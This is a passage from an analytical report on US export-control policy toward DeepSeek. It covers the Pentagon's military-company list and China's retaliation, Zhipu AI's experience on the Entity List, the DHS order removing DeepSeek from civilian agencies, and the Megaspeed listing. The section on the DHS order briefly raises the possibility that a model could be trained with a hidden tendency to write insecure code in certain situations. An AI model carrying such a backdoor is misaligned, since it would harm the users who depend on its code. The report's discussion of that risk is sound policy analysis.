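- On 7 August a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that the judge found factual flaws in all three of the Pentagon's reasons.
- An appeals court partly reversed a ruling against the drone maker DJI, because the lower court had upheld the designation with reasoning that the Pentagon had not given.
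- On 18 August the same court ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, notice and a chance to respond before designating it again.

DJI and Hesai stayed on the list while their cases continued, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026). The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec in November, but according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026), the judge left the Pentagon free to issue a new designation with a more accurate account of the evidence.

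CXMT has had no such success so far. Some lawmakers want to go further than either list. In November Senator Tom Cotton called for banning CXMT from the American market, according to the German technology site Dr. Web's *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* (Seyfferth, 2026). Such a ban would restrict CXMT's sales rather than its purchases.

### China's countermeasures of 22 June

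China's commerce ministry said on 13 June that it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the listings, CNA reported in *China 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms* (2026). In Geopolitechs' translation, the ministry accused the US of disregarding what Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing the month before, and threatened "firm and forceful countermeasures" unless the US revoked the listings, which it did not do.

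On 22 June the ministry put ten American entities on its export control list, with immediate effect. Chinese exporters can no longer send them dual-use items unless the ministry approves a special case. The ban also covers people and companies in other countries who pass on such items from China. Most of the ten work in defence, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, Oshkosh Defense and L3Harris Maritime Services. The ten also include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are part of the American effort to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths.

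On the same day, China's finance ministry barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies, among them Lockheed Martin and the defence businesses of Boeing and Raytheon. Tao and Qi (2026) report in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*, a Global Times article, that the ministry exempted products from American-funded companies operating in China.

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said that China imposed the export ban because the US had wrongly added more Chinese companies to the Pentagon's list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The finance ministry's notice on government purchases, as Geopolitechs translates it, refers only to "relevant laws and regulations". The link to the Pentagon's list is still clear, because both countries banned government purchases and China did so eight days before the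 Pentagon's ban took effect.

Geopolitechs judged the response largely symbolic. The US has embargoed arms sales to China since 1989, so most of the 46 companies had little Chinese government business to lose. MP Materials and USA Rare Earth were already unlikely to get Chinese raw materials or separation technology. But China had never before used a purchasing ban against American companies, and it could extend the ban to businesses that do sell a lot there.

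### Why the Pentagon acted while Commerce waited

Unlike BIS, the Pentagon had a legal deadline for publishing. This explains part of the difference, but the deadline was not very rigid in practice. The list is supposed to be updated annually, yet this update came 17 months after the previous one, published on 7 January 2025. O'Keeffe also notes that Congress first ordered such a list in 1999 and waited more than two decades for one. A government determined to avoid a dispute with China could have delayed again or published a shorter list.

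Different people are also in charge of the two lists. Kessler, the BIS head who was reportedly reluctant to list Chinese companies, has no say over the Pentagon's list. But the departments were not working in isolation, since the White House had intervened over the Pentagon's list in February and had four months to stop the June version. It evidently did not object strongly enough to do so, even though the Beijing summit had taken place less than a month earlier.

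Officials may also have expected little reaction from China. When the Pentagon added Tencent and the battery maker CATL in 2025, Beijing complained but took no visible countermeasures. The Geopolitechs article, by a close follower of Chinese policy, had put the chance of retaliation in June at about 30 percent. Adding companies to the Entity List looked riskier after China's response to the Affiliates Rule. So the administration may have applied the same caution to both lists and judged the Pentagon's less risky.

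This fits the different effects of the two lists. Alibaba and BYD do not depend on Pentagon contracts. On the day of the announcement, Alibaba's shares in New York fell about 1 percent and BYD's fell 0.7 percent, although the February list had already given investors some warning. An Entity List entry for CXMT could cut a large manufacturer off from American equipment, parts and software, and its American suppliers could lose those sales. Keeping CXMT on the Pentagon's list costs American suppliers almost nothing and may help Micron.

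At least one analyst drew this distinction before Reuters published its article. Michael Hirson of 22V Research, a research firm, did not expect Commerce or the Treasury to add more formal restrictions in 2026, because Washington wanted stable relations, according to the financial news site investingLive (2026). Hirson was right about Entity List entries under China, at least until early December, but he was too optimistic about Commerce overall, which restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres in November.

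The reported reason for not adding DeepSeek to the Entity List is therefore still plausible, but in a narrower form. In June 2026 the administration was plainly willing to annoy Beijing and to label companies much larger than DeepSeek as military. It seems to have avoided measures that would cut Chinese companies off from American goods and give China a reason to do the same to the US. CXMT is better evidence for this than DeepSeek, which was on neither list and might have stayed off the Pentagon's for reasons unrelated to diplomacy.

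China's countermeasures came six days after Reuters' article, so they cannot explain the original delay, but they may have helped to prolong it. Beijing restricted exports to ten American entities in response to the Pentagon's list, which does not itself restrict exports, so US officials deciding whether to publish more than 100 Entity List entries had good reason to expect a larger response.

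## Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI developer listed in January 2025

Zhipu AI is the best guide to what an Entity List entry would do to DeepSeek. The Beijing company, also known as Z.ai, develops the GLM series of language models. BIS added it to the list in January 2025. Zhipu has since released better models, sold shares in Hong Kong and won customers abroad, so the listing did not cripple it. It is much harder to tell whether Zhipu would have done better without the listing, because it also faced the chip controls that apply to every Chinese company.

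Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, it was China's largest independent developer of general-purpose language models by revenue in 2024, and the second largest overall. The Wire China, a business magazine, calls it the oldest of the country's AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least $1 billion) and the first of them to be added to the Entity List.

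That is true only of the newer companies that build large language models. Under Trump, BIS listed the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in 2019, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and units of the technology group Inspur in March 2025. It listed Zhipu under Biden. Since both administrations had listed Chinese AI organisations, officials seem unlikely to have held back DeepSeek's listing because they doubted that an AI developer belonged on the list.

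### The rule and its reasons

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump returned to office. It added Zhipu and nine subsidiaries to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed all ten for advancing China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research".

BIS did not name a military customer, a contract or a weapon. It was more specific about an eleventh company in the same rule, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, which it said was helping to develop lithography, the technology for printing circuits onto chips, for advanced Chinese factories. It also had more evidence about Sophgo, a chip company it listed around the same time. According to Malay Mail (2025), a chip found in a Huawei AI system matched one that Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

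The committee may have had detailed evidence about Zhipu that it did not publish. But its published reason is less substantial than what the State Department official told Reuters about DeepSeek, including that the company provided services to military research institutes. If officials could support even part of that account, DeepSeek would have been at least as easy to list as Zhipu.

Suppliers need a licence to send any of the ten companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covers exports from the US, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country. BIS did not give the companies a footnote 4 designation, which would have brought more foreign-made products under the rules. Goods already on their way on 16 January had until 18 February to arrive.

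The committee also used the rule to remove three Indian organisations from the list, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the removals would reduce barriers to energy cooperation with India, so foreign policy influenced the list before the truce with China. But the committee voted for the Indian removals and BIS published them with an explanation, whereas Commerce, according to Reuters' sources, held back a decision on DeepSeek that the committee had already made.

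### Zhipu's reply

Zhipu responded on the Chinese messaging service WeChat on 15 January, before the rule took effect. It objected strongly and said the decision lacked a factual basis. It also said the listing would not substantially affect its business because it had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. In a translation by Geopolitechs (2025), the company promised to keep taking part in global AI development.

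Zhipu had an obvious reason to reassure people. It had raised about $410 million the month before, TechCentral (2025) reported, and would soon need more. But it later repeated the claim more precisely, telling investors before its Hong Kong share sale that it had not relied on any items subject to the EAR between 2022 and mid-2025, and that the listing had therefore not materially affected its business or finances.

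Companies have to be more careful in such disclosures than in a WeChat post, so this is better evidence. But Zhipu may still have depended on American hardware, because it bought much of its computing power as a service from other companies. A developer that rents servers can run its models on thousands of American chips without buying any.

Zhipu's directors expected no material harm in the near future, provided that the US did not widen the EAR or add more of the group's companies to the Entity List. In November 2026 the US tightened its rules on computing power abroad, though the new rule applies to Chinese companies generally.

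### Models and customers after the listing

Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2025, 86 percent more than a year earlier, partly because it was buying more computing services and hardware. In July it released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters. By Zhipu's calculation, the model averaged 63.2 on 12 standard tests of reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, ranking third in the world. The leading model averaged 65.0.

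In June 2026, Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to all subscribers to its coding service, and by October anyone could download the weights of GLM-5.3. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

Some observers expected the listing to hurt Zhipu more outside China than inside it. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that it would damage partnerships and business confidence. Foreign companies can legally buy from Zhipu, but they might worry about further US action or about losing their own American suppliers.

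The early sales figures do not show this. Most of Zhipu's revenue comes from installing models on customers' own computers. In Southeast Asia, this business brought in about 1.1 million yuan in 2024 and 17.9 million in the first half of 2025, or 11 percent of Zhipu's installation revenue for that half. These sums are small enough that a few contracts could account for the whole increase. The figures also do not show how many customers in Europe or elsewhere decided against Zhipu because of the listing.

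### Raising money

Zhipu had even less trouble raising money from investors. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported a price of HK$116.20 a share, which valued the company at $6.7 billion. The shares began trading on 8 January 2026, almost a year after the Entity List rule. Conventus Law puts the proceeds at about HK$4.35 billion and describes the sale as the world's first IPO by a large AI model developer.

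By June, Zhipu's shares had risen about 2,000 percent and the company was worth $128 billion, according to Dina's *Zhipu share sale* (2026). In July, Zhipu launched a second sale to raise about US$4 billion, mostly for research and development. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) gives a price range of HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 a share, so even the lowest price was nearly 14 times what investors had paid in January. Lee's *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* describes a plan to raise up to 15 billion yuan more in Shanghai.

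American restrictions may even have helped Zhipu's share price. On 15 June it jumped by as much as 48 percent after Chinese technology media reported that the US had put two of Anthropic's Claude models under export controls. 金融界's *智谱一度飙升48%！海外顶尖模型遭出口管制，AI国产替代逻辑再被引爆* (2026) argued that Chinese companies would switch to domestic models and that GLM-5.2 was well placed to replace Claude for programming. Investors may be wrong about that demand, but the jump suggests that Zhipu's place on the Entity List did not put them off.

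The Entity List does not stop anyone from buying shares in the companies on it. Zhipu did exclude American investors from its first share sale in Hong Kong, probably because of a separate US rule on investment in Chinese AI that took effect in January 2025.

Zhipu's share price cannot show how investors first reacted to the Entity List decision either. Economists often estimate the effect of a new restriction by comparing a company's shares with the wider market in the days around the announcement, but Zhipu was still private in January 2025. The later rise in its shares reflects both general enthusiasm for AI and any harm from the restriction.

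### Separating the listing from the chip controls

eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports that the listing limited Zhipu's access to some American technologies and suppliers, but does not name any. It distinguishes this from the general controls on advanced chips, which forced many Chinese developers to work with less powerful hardware. TechCentral also noted in January 2025 that those controls were already keeping Zhipu from the best chips. The listing could also have cost the company ordinary American goods or support contracts.

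Two reported causes of delay to Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, do not depend on the company's place on the Entity List. Zhipu had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation. The same source said the new US rule on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

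Moonshot, a Chinese competitor that BIS has not listed, expects similar trouble. It usually has a major release every six months, and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. If the Entity List were the main constraint on Chinese developers, Zhipu should be much worse off than Moonshot. The comparison suggests that access to computing power matters more than the listing, though two companies are too few to prove much, especially as they differ in finances and technology.

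It is also a little surprising that the November rule could delay Zhipu at all. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips abroad unless they were on a US trade blacklist, and Zhipu had been on one since that January. If Zhipu was still using such chips in late 2026, the listing had not stopped it from renting them abroad.

One possible explanation is that Zhipu used a company that BIS had not listed. The ten listed companies are all in mainland China and do not include a Singapore subsidiary that Zhipu has owned since 2023. The Affiliates Rule would have covered that subsidiary but was in force for only six weeks. Alternatively, the new rule may affect Zhipu indirectly, for instance if Chinese companies that lose access to chips abroad compete with Zhipu for chips in China.

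### What a listing would change for DeepSeek

Suppose BIS listed DeepSeek on the same terms as Zhipu, with a licence requirement for all items subject to the EAR, a presumption of denial and no footnote 4. The effects would vary a great deal from one kind of transaction to another:

| Transaction | Without a listing, early December 2026 | With a listing on Zhipu's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling DeepSeek advanced Nvidia chips | Licence needed, with approval possible for some chips | Licence needed, with refusal likely |
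| Selling it ordinary American servers and components | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed, with refusal likely |
| Selling it American software | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed, unless the software is published |
| Downloading weights it has already published | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hosting its models in the US | Allowed | Allowed, but sending DeepSeek unpublished code or technical advice would need a licence |
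| Buying its services as a private customer | Allowed | Allowed, but sending it some unpublished files could need a licence |

### Chips and servers

A listing would change little for the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwells. A supplier already needs a licence to send them to China and is unlikely to get one. A second licence requirement would probably not deter smugglers who ignore the existing one.

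Trump has agreed to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip. DeepSeek may still get a licence for it while unlisted, but if it were listed, its applications would face a presumption of denial, as Zhipu's already do. Leaving DeepSeek off the list may therefore give it an advantage over Zhipu.

A listing would also cover American chips that are too weak to fall under the general controls. But many processors are made in Taiwan, and those shipped directly from there to China may be outside the EAR if they are below the control thresholds. To restrict DeepSeek's supply of these processors too, the committee would probably have to add a footnote 4 designation, which it did not do with Zhipu.

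Listing DeepSeek would change the law most for ordinary equipment. An American company can usually sell DeepSeek network switches, storage drives or cooling equipment without a licence from BIS. After a listing, it would need a licence for all of them. A distributor in Shanghai would also need one to sell DeepSeek American switches already in its warehouse, because the requirement covers transfers within China.

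DeepSeek could still buy many foreign-made servers, as long as controlled American parts made up less than 25 percent of their value. A Chinese manufacturer would need a licence to sell DeepSeek a $10,000 server containing $3,000 worth of such parts, but could avoid this by replacing enough of them to get below 25 percent.

The practical effect would depend on how easily DeepSeek could find substitutes. Waiting a few extra weeks for a switch would be a nuisance, but losing a component that a large computing cluster depends on could be more serious if no Chinese company made one as good.

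BIS would also have to list the right companies. If the hedge fund High-Flyer bought the servers and let DeepSeek use them remotely, listing DeepSeek alone might not stop the purchase. The committee partly avoided this problem with Zhipu by naming nine subsidiaries along with the parent.

### Software

American developers can generally sell DeepSeek commercial software without a licence, unless the product is on the Commerce Control List. A listing would require them to get a licence for paid programs and for updates that only customers receive. DeepSeek could keep using the copies it already had, but they would gradually become outdated.

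Most open-source software would remain available, including many tools for training and running models. Programs that run entirely on the supplier's servers are a harder case, because the customer may never receive the software.

### Published models and American users

A listing would not affect the weights DeepSeek has already published, and the company could keep publishing new ones. Zhipu did so with GLM-5.3, whose weights were available for download 21 months after Zhipu was listed, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

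China's own export controls could restrict such releases more than an American listing would. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed rules for 23 AI technologies with uses in cyber security. The draft would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of those that find software vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered general-purpose models with these abilities, Chinese developers might have to withhold the weights of some models.

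An American cloud company could go on hosting DeepSeek's models after a listing, because it can run a downloaded copy without sending anything to Hangzhou. It would have to be more careful about working with DeepSeek directly. In his January letter, Moolenaar described how Nvidia helped DeepSeek get better results from the H800. Giving DeepSeek unpublished technical advice of that kind would need a licence, but publishing it for everyone generally would not.

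If DeepSeek were listed, private customers in the US could still pay for its app or for access to its models. Zhipu reported a little revenue in the first half of 2025 from a group of countries that included the US, so its listing had not ended such sales entirely. The federal government has separate rules for its own agencies.

However, using DeepSeek's service also means sending it information. An American engineer who pastes unpublished source code into the chatbot may be exporting software to a company in China. Today that usually needs no licence unless the code is sensitive enough to be on the Commerce Control List. If DeepSeek were listed, even ordinary unpublished code could need one. Businesses that noticed this might ban the app at work, although they could avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines.

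### The argument that a listing is mostly symbolic

A sceptic could reasonably say that listing DeepSeek would achieve little. The US already controls the chips that matter most, DeepSeek gives its models away, and Chinese companies can supply many of the ordinary goods it needs. Zhipu has spent nearly two years on the list and is now worth many times what it was before. On this view, the US would risk a dispute over rare earths for a largely symbolic measure.

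Zhipu's growth is good evidence that a Chinese AI developer can survive a listing, but weak evidence that a listing does no harm. Zhipu might have trained better models, or trained them sooner, with easier access to American goods. Its success in raising money also does not show that it could buy the hardware it wanted.

The sceptic's argument is strongest when the US refuses advanced chips to every Chinese company. It weakens once the government licenses sales to some companies, because being on the list then affects which companies get chips. If H200 sales to China go ahead on a large scale, a listing could prevent DeepSeek from buying thousands of processors that its unlisted competitors can buy. Otherwise, a listing would mainly affect DeepSeek's access to servers, software and technical support.

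Even a largely symbolic measure can cause diplomatic problems, as China's response to the Pentagon's list showed. An official who thought listing DeepSeek would do little for security would therefore still have had reason to worry about Beijing's reaction, and less reason to risk it.

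## The order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies

On 20 October 2026 the US government published an order that bars DeepSeek's products from the computer systems of its civilian agencies. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had issued it during the summer, within weeks of Reuters' report on the unpublished Entity List entries. The administration was therefore willing to formally call DeepSeek a security risk while reportedly keeping it off the Entity List. The order limits only the government's use of DeepSeek's products, so it doesn't affect what the company can buy.

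### From recommendation to order

Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Exclusion means agencies stop buying from a supplier, and removal means they take out any of its products they already have. Congress passed the Act when officials were worried about equipment from Huawei and software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

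The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from the White House budget office, the intelligence agencies and several departments, including Homeland Security, Defense and Commerce. The council assesses suppliers and can recommend an order but cannot issue one. It must notify the supplier, give its reasons as far as national security allows, and give it 30 days to reply.

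The Homeland Security secretary then makes the decision for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the most secret systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), Mullin acted after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", and sent a copy of the order to Russell Vought, who runs the budget office.

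In principle, this gave DeepSeek more chance to defend itself than it would get before an Entity List vote, which the committee can hold without telling the company. A supplier can also challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington, but DeepSeek might not succeed there. That court has upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, based on a reading of the 2018 Act that Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes as broad.

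### What agencies must stop buying and remove

The ban on purchases covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their information technology products, and took effect as soon as Mullin issued the order. Bot Mutiny reports that the ban also applies to agencies' lists of approved products, their service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces. "Affiliates" could well include High-Flyer, which the suspended Affiliates Rule would not have covered.

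Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This last phrase matters a great deal, because DeepSeek's models are free to download and other companies build products on them. It is also rather vague. A literal reading would produce roughly these results:

| Product on an agency's system | Does the order cover it? |
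| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own app or website | Yes |
| An American company's help-desk assistant that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model in Virginia | Almost certainly, even though no data goes to China |
| Another developer's model, trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs | Probably, but an agency would struggle to find out |
| Software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code | Possibly, though removing all such software would be impractical |
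| A model from another Chinese developer, such as Alibaba's Qwen | No, unless the developer built it with DeepSeek's models |

As Bot Mutiny describes the order, the instruction to remove DeepSeek mentions third-party products, but the ban on purchases doesn't. In theory, an agency could buy the help-desk assistant and then have to remove it, so in practice it would have to avoid buying it as well as using it.

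Finding third-party products that use DeepSeek's models may be the hardest part of carrying out the order. An agency can quickly block DeepSeek's website, but a supplier may not advertise which model its software uses, and may change it from month to month. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking third-party products a major challenge. The agencies are responsible for this work, and the order contains no estimate of the cost.

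Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to the Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Even a company that sells to the government can use it, as long as the DeepSeek-based product stays off an agency's systems.

### Exempt systems and exceptions

The order does not apply to national security systems or to systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence, because the 2018 Act leaves both to other officials. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that a law from December 2025 already covered the intelligence agencies' national security systems. This appears to be section 6604, which AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems* reproduces. The section requires the director of national intelligence to write standards for removing DeepSeek, including from systems that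 contractors run.

A civilian agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product needs a written exception from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. The request must include a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function or a national interest, and any other ways to reduce the risk. An agency that tests Chinese models for security flaws would have an obvious case, since it needs copies to test.

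News reports disagree about the deadline for requests. Johnson (2026) writes in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that agencies must apply 60 days in advance. Bot Mutiny quotes the order as allowing requests "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", which is probably the right reading. On that reading, the deadline was 22 September, 60 days after the order's listed date of 24 July and four weeks before the public could read about it. Agencies may have known in time, but some of their suppliers probably did not.

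Until an agency has finished removing DeepSeek, Homeland Security encourages but does not require it to monitor traffic in and out of its network, log more activity and flag anything unusual.

### The risks Homeland Security cited

Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), a short item based on the BBC's coverage, states that the department did not specify the security threats behind its decision. In fact, the order has a section on them. Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors", most of which concern data:

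- DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure.
- Opening an account gives the company personal information and may let it track the user's device.
- Anything that an official or contractor types into the app may end up in China, where it could yield "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes.
- The iPhone app has several critical vulnerabilities, according to an analysis by the security company NowSecure.
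- The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

This is a good case for removing the app, and it is easy to check because the order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's own privacy policy. An agency does not need proof of spying to decide that officials should not send their work to servers in another country. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) notes that the public order does not report a confirmed breach.

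The case against downloaded models is weaker. If an agency runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers, nobody in China sees the prompts, so the only remaining concern is malware and vulnerabilities. Weights in modern file formats are just numbers, and ordinary malware is more likely to be in the software around them. A developer could still train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and nobody can reliably rule that out by inspecting the weights. Mullin's "may contain" suggests the department had not found such a flaw, or did not want to disclose one.

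A year earlier, lawmakers had urged the Commerce Department to look for backdoors in DeepSeek's models in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model* (2025). They also recalled that Congress had funded a multibillion-dollar programme to remove Huawei equipment from American networks. The comparison supports acting before a product becomes expensive to replace, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's models have a backdoor.

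Johnson also points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to other Chinese and American models. Every online chatbot receives its users' prompts. DeepSeek differs from American services in where those prompts go and who can demand them, but other Chinese AI services are much the same in this respect.

None of the risks that Johnson and Bot Mutiny report from the order concerns military work, smuggled chips or distillation. Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the order in broader terms, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party used DeepSeek to "spy, steal, and subvert export controls". Of these accusations, only spying resembles Mullin's reasons. The order is therefore poor evidence for the accusations that would matter most to the End-User Review Committee.

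### The gap before publication

The order lists 24 July as its original release date. The government filed the notice with the Federal Register on 19 October, 87 days later, and published it the next day. Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, which would make the gap nearly four months. EconoTimes noticed the discrepancy but found no explanation for it in the order, and the department has not explained the delay.

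Officials may have held the notice back for diplomatic reasons, much as Reuters' sources described for the Entity List. The two governments had not yet extended the trade truce in July, but by mid-October they had agreed to do so. Nobody has reported this motive for the DeepSeek order, though, and the reason may have been more routine. The department might have wanted agencies to remove the products, or at least request exceptions, before it disclosed publicly that they might have them.

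The delay in publishing the order also mattered less than a similar delay for an Entity List entry would, because an entry has no effect until BIS publishes it. The order bound agencies from the day Mullin issued it, and the department could send it to them directly.

### Earlier bans on government devices

Many public bodies had restricted DeepSeek long before the order, most within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use it. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025.

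Virginia became the third US state to ban DeepSeek from government devices, after Texas and New York, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The governor's 11 February order covers state employees, contractors who use state equipment, and anyone on a state-run wireless network. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills against DeepSeek and other Chinese models.

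The Commerce Department banned DeepSeek from its employees' devices in March 2025, according to Global Trade Alert. It was among the earlier federal bodies to stop using DeepSeek, and it later reportedly kept the company off the Entity List. The two decisions are consistent, because removing an app from staff phones doesn't affect anyone's exports and is unlikely to provoke retaliation from Beijing.

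Before Mullin's order, each civilian agency mostly decided for itself. The order sets a common rule and covers models inside other companies' products, which a ban on the app can easily miss. It is less permanent than a law. The Homeland Security secretary must review it within a year and annually after that, and could presumably withdraw it.

### Proposals to go further

A Senate bill would put a ban into law. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the White House budget office would have 60 days from enactment to develop standards for removing DeepSeek. The bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High-Flyer or a company High-Flyer owns. Mullin's order also covers American products that run a downloaded DeepSeek model, which the bill's wording might not.

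Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act is much broader. He says it would ban all AI models developed in "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems. That would close a gap in Mullin's order, which names no Chinese developer except DeepSeek. A civilian agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi without breaking the order, though many of the same arguments about data apply to their online services.

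The drawback of a rule based on a model's country of origin is that it treats all uses alike, even though a chatbot that sends prompts to Hangzhou poses very different risks from a copy that runs on a disconnected computer in Maryland. The rule would also have to specify whether a Chinese model still counts as Chinese after an American company has spent months retraining it.

### What the order costs DeepSeek

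Suppose an American software company sells the Department of Agriculture an assistant that runs DeepSeek's V4-Flash on servers in Virginia. Under Mullin's order, the department has to remove it. The software company either loses the contract or switches to another model. DeepSeek loses very little, because it gives the model away and probably earned nothing from the sale. It can still buy American network switches for its data centre.

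An Entity List entry would have nearly the opposite effect from the order. The Department of Agriculture could keep using its assistant, but DeepSeek would have trouble buying the switches.

The two measures also address different problems. A listing would not prevent officials from sending secrets to China, and keeping DeepSeek's models out of the Department of Agriculture would not prevent the company from helping the Chinese military or buying smuggled chips. An administration that believed all of the accusations would have reason to do both.

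Beijing's reaction reflected how little harm the order did, and was much milder than the export bans that followed the Pentagon's list in June. At a briefing on 20 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests.

### Naming DeepSeek in public

The procedure makes it unlikely that the order was the administration's response to the Reuters report, which had made it look soft on DeepSeek five weeks before the order's listed date. If the council gave DeepSeek the full 30 days to reply, it must have finished its assessment and sent its notice by about 24 June. If Johnson's date of 26 June is right, the notice went out in May at the latest, before Reuters published its report.

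The administration had also faced criticism in March, when Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) contrasted the Pentagon's threat to blacklist Anthropic, and Trump's instruction that every federal agency stop using its technology, with the lack of similar Pentagon restrictions on Chinese developers. The headline was slightly overstated because bans already covered DeepSeek in parts of the government, but no order barred it from all civilian agencies until the summer.

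In a public advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of extracting "billions of tokens" (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Bot Mutiny notes that Mullin's order does not cite this advisory, which is unsurprising if he signed the order in July. The accusation went well beyond data privacy, and it came in the same month that the two governments agreed to extend their truce.

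So a general reluctance to offend Beijing by naming DeepSeek cannot explain why the company was still not on the Entity List, but a reluctance to cut off its supplies could, since neither the order nor the advisory stopped American companies from selling to it. The White House budget office, which sits on the council, evidently did not prevent the order. Mullin had no power over the Entity List, so his willingness to act is not evidence of what Kessler or Lutnick would have done.

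## The November 2026 listing of Megaspeed and the rule on remote access to chips

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent from foreign data centres, and a week later it added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Both measures were aimed at Chinese companies' use of American chips outside China. Neither is known to name DeepSeek, but the rule applies to it because it covers every company with headquarters in China.

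### Megaspeed and six other companies

Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It was a major customer of Nvidia, and US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia's chips to China. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) reports that the listing took effect when BIS filed the rule on 23 November, two days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

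BIS also listed Megaspeed's parent company Swiftdata, three subsidiaries under Malaysia and one in Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, listing Swiftdata would probably have covered Megaspeed and its subsidiaries automatically. With the rule suspended, BIS had to name each of them.

These were probably the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. They carry the usual terms, a licence requirement for everything subject to the EAR and a presumption of denial.

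BIS acted because of a "significant risk" that the seven companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not claim that anyone had diverted a chip, and the standard for listing did not require it to.

The government had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years. In a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November, it and the Commerce Department gave this account:

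- In 2024 Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

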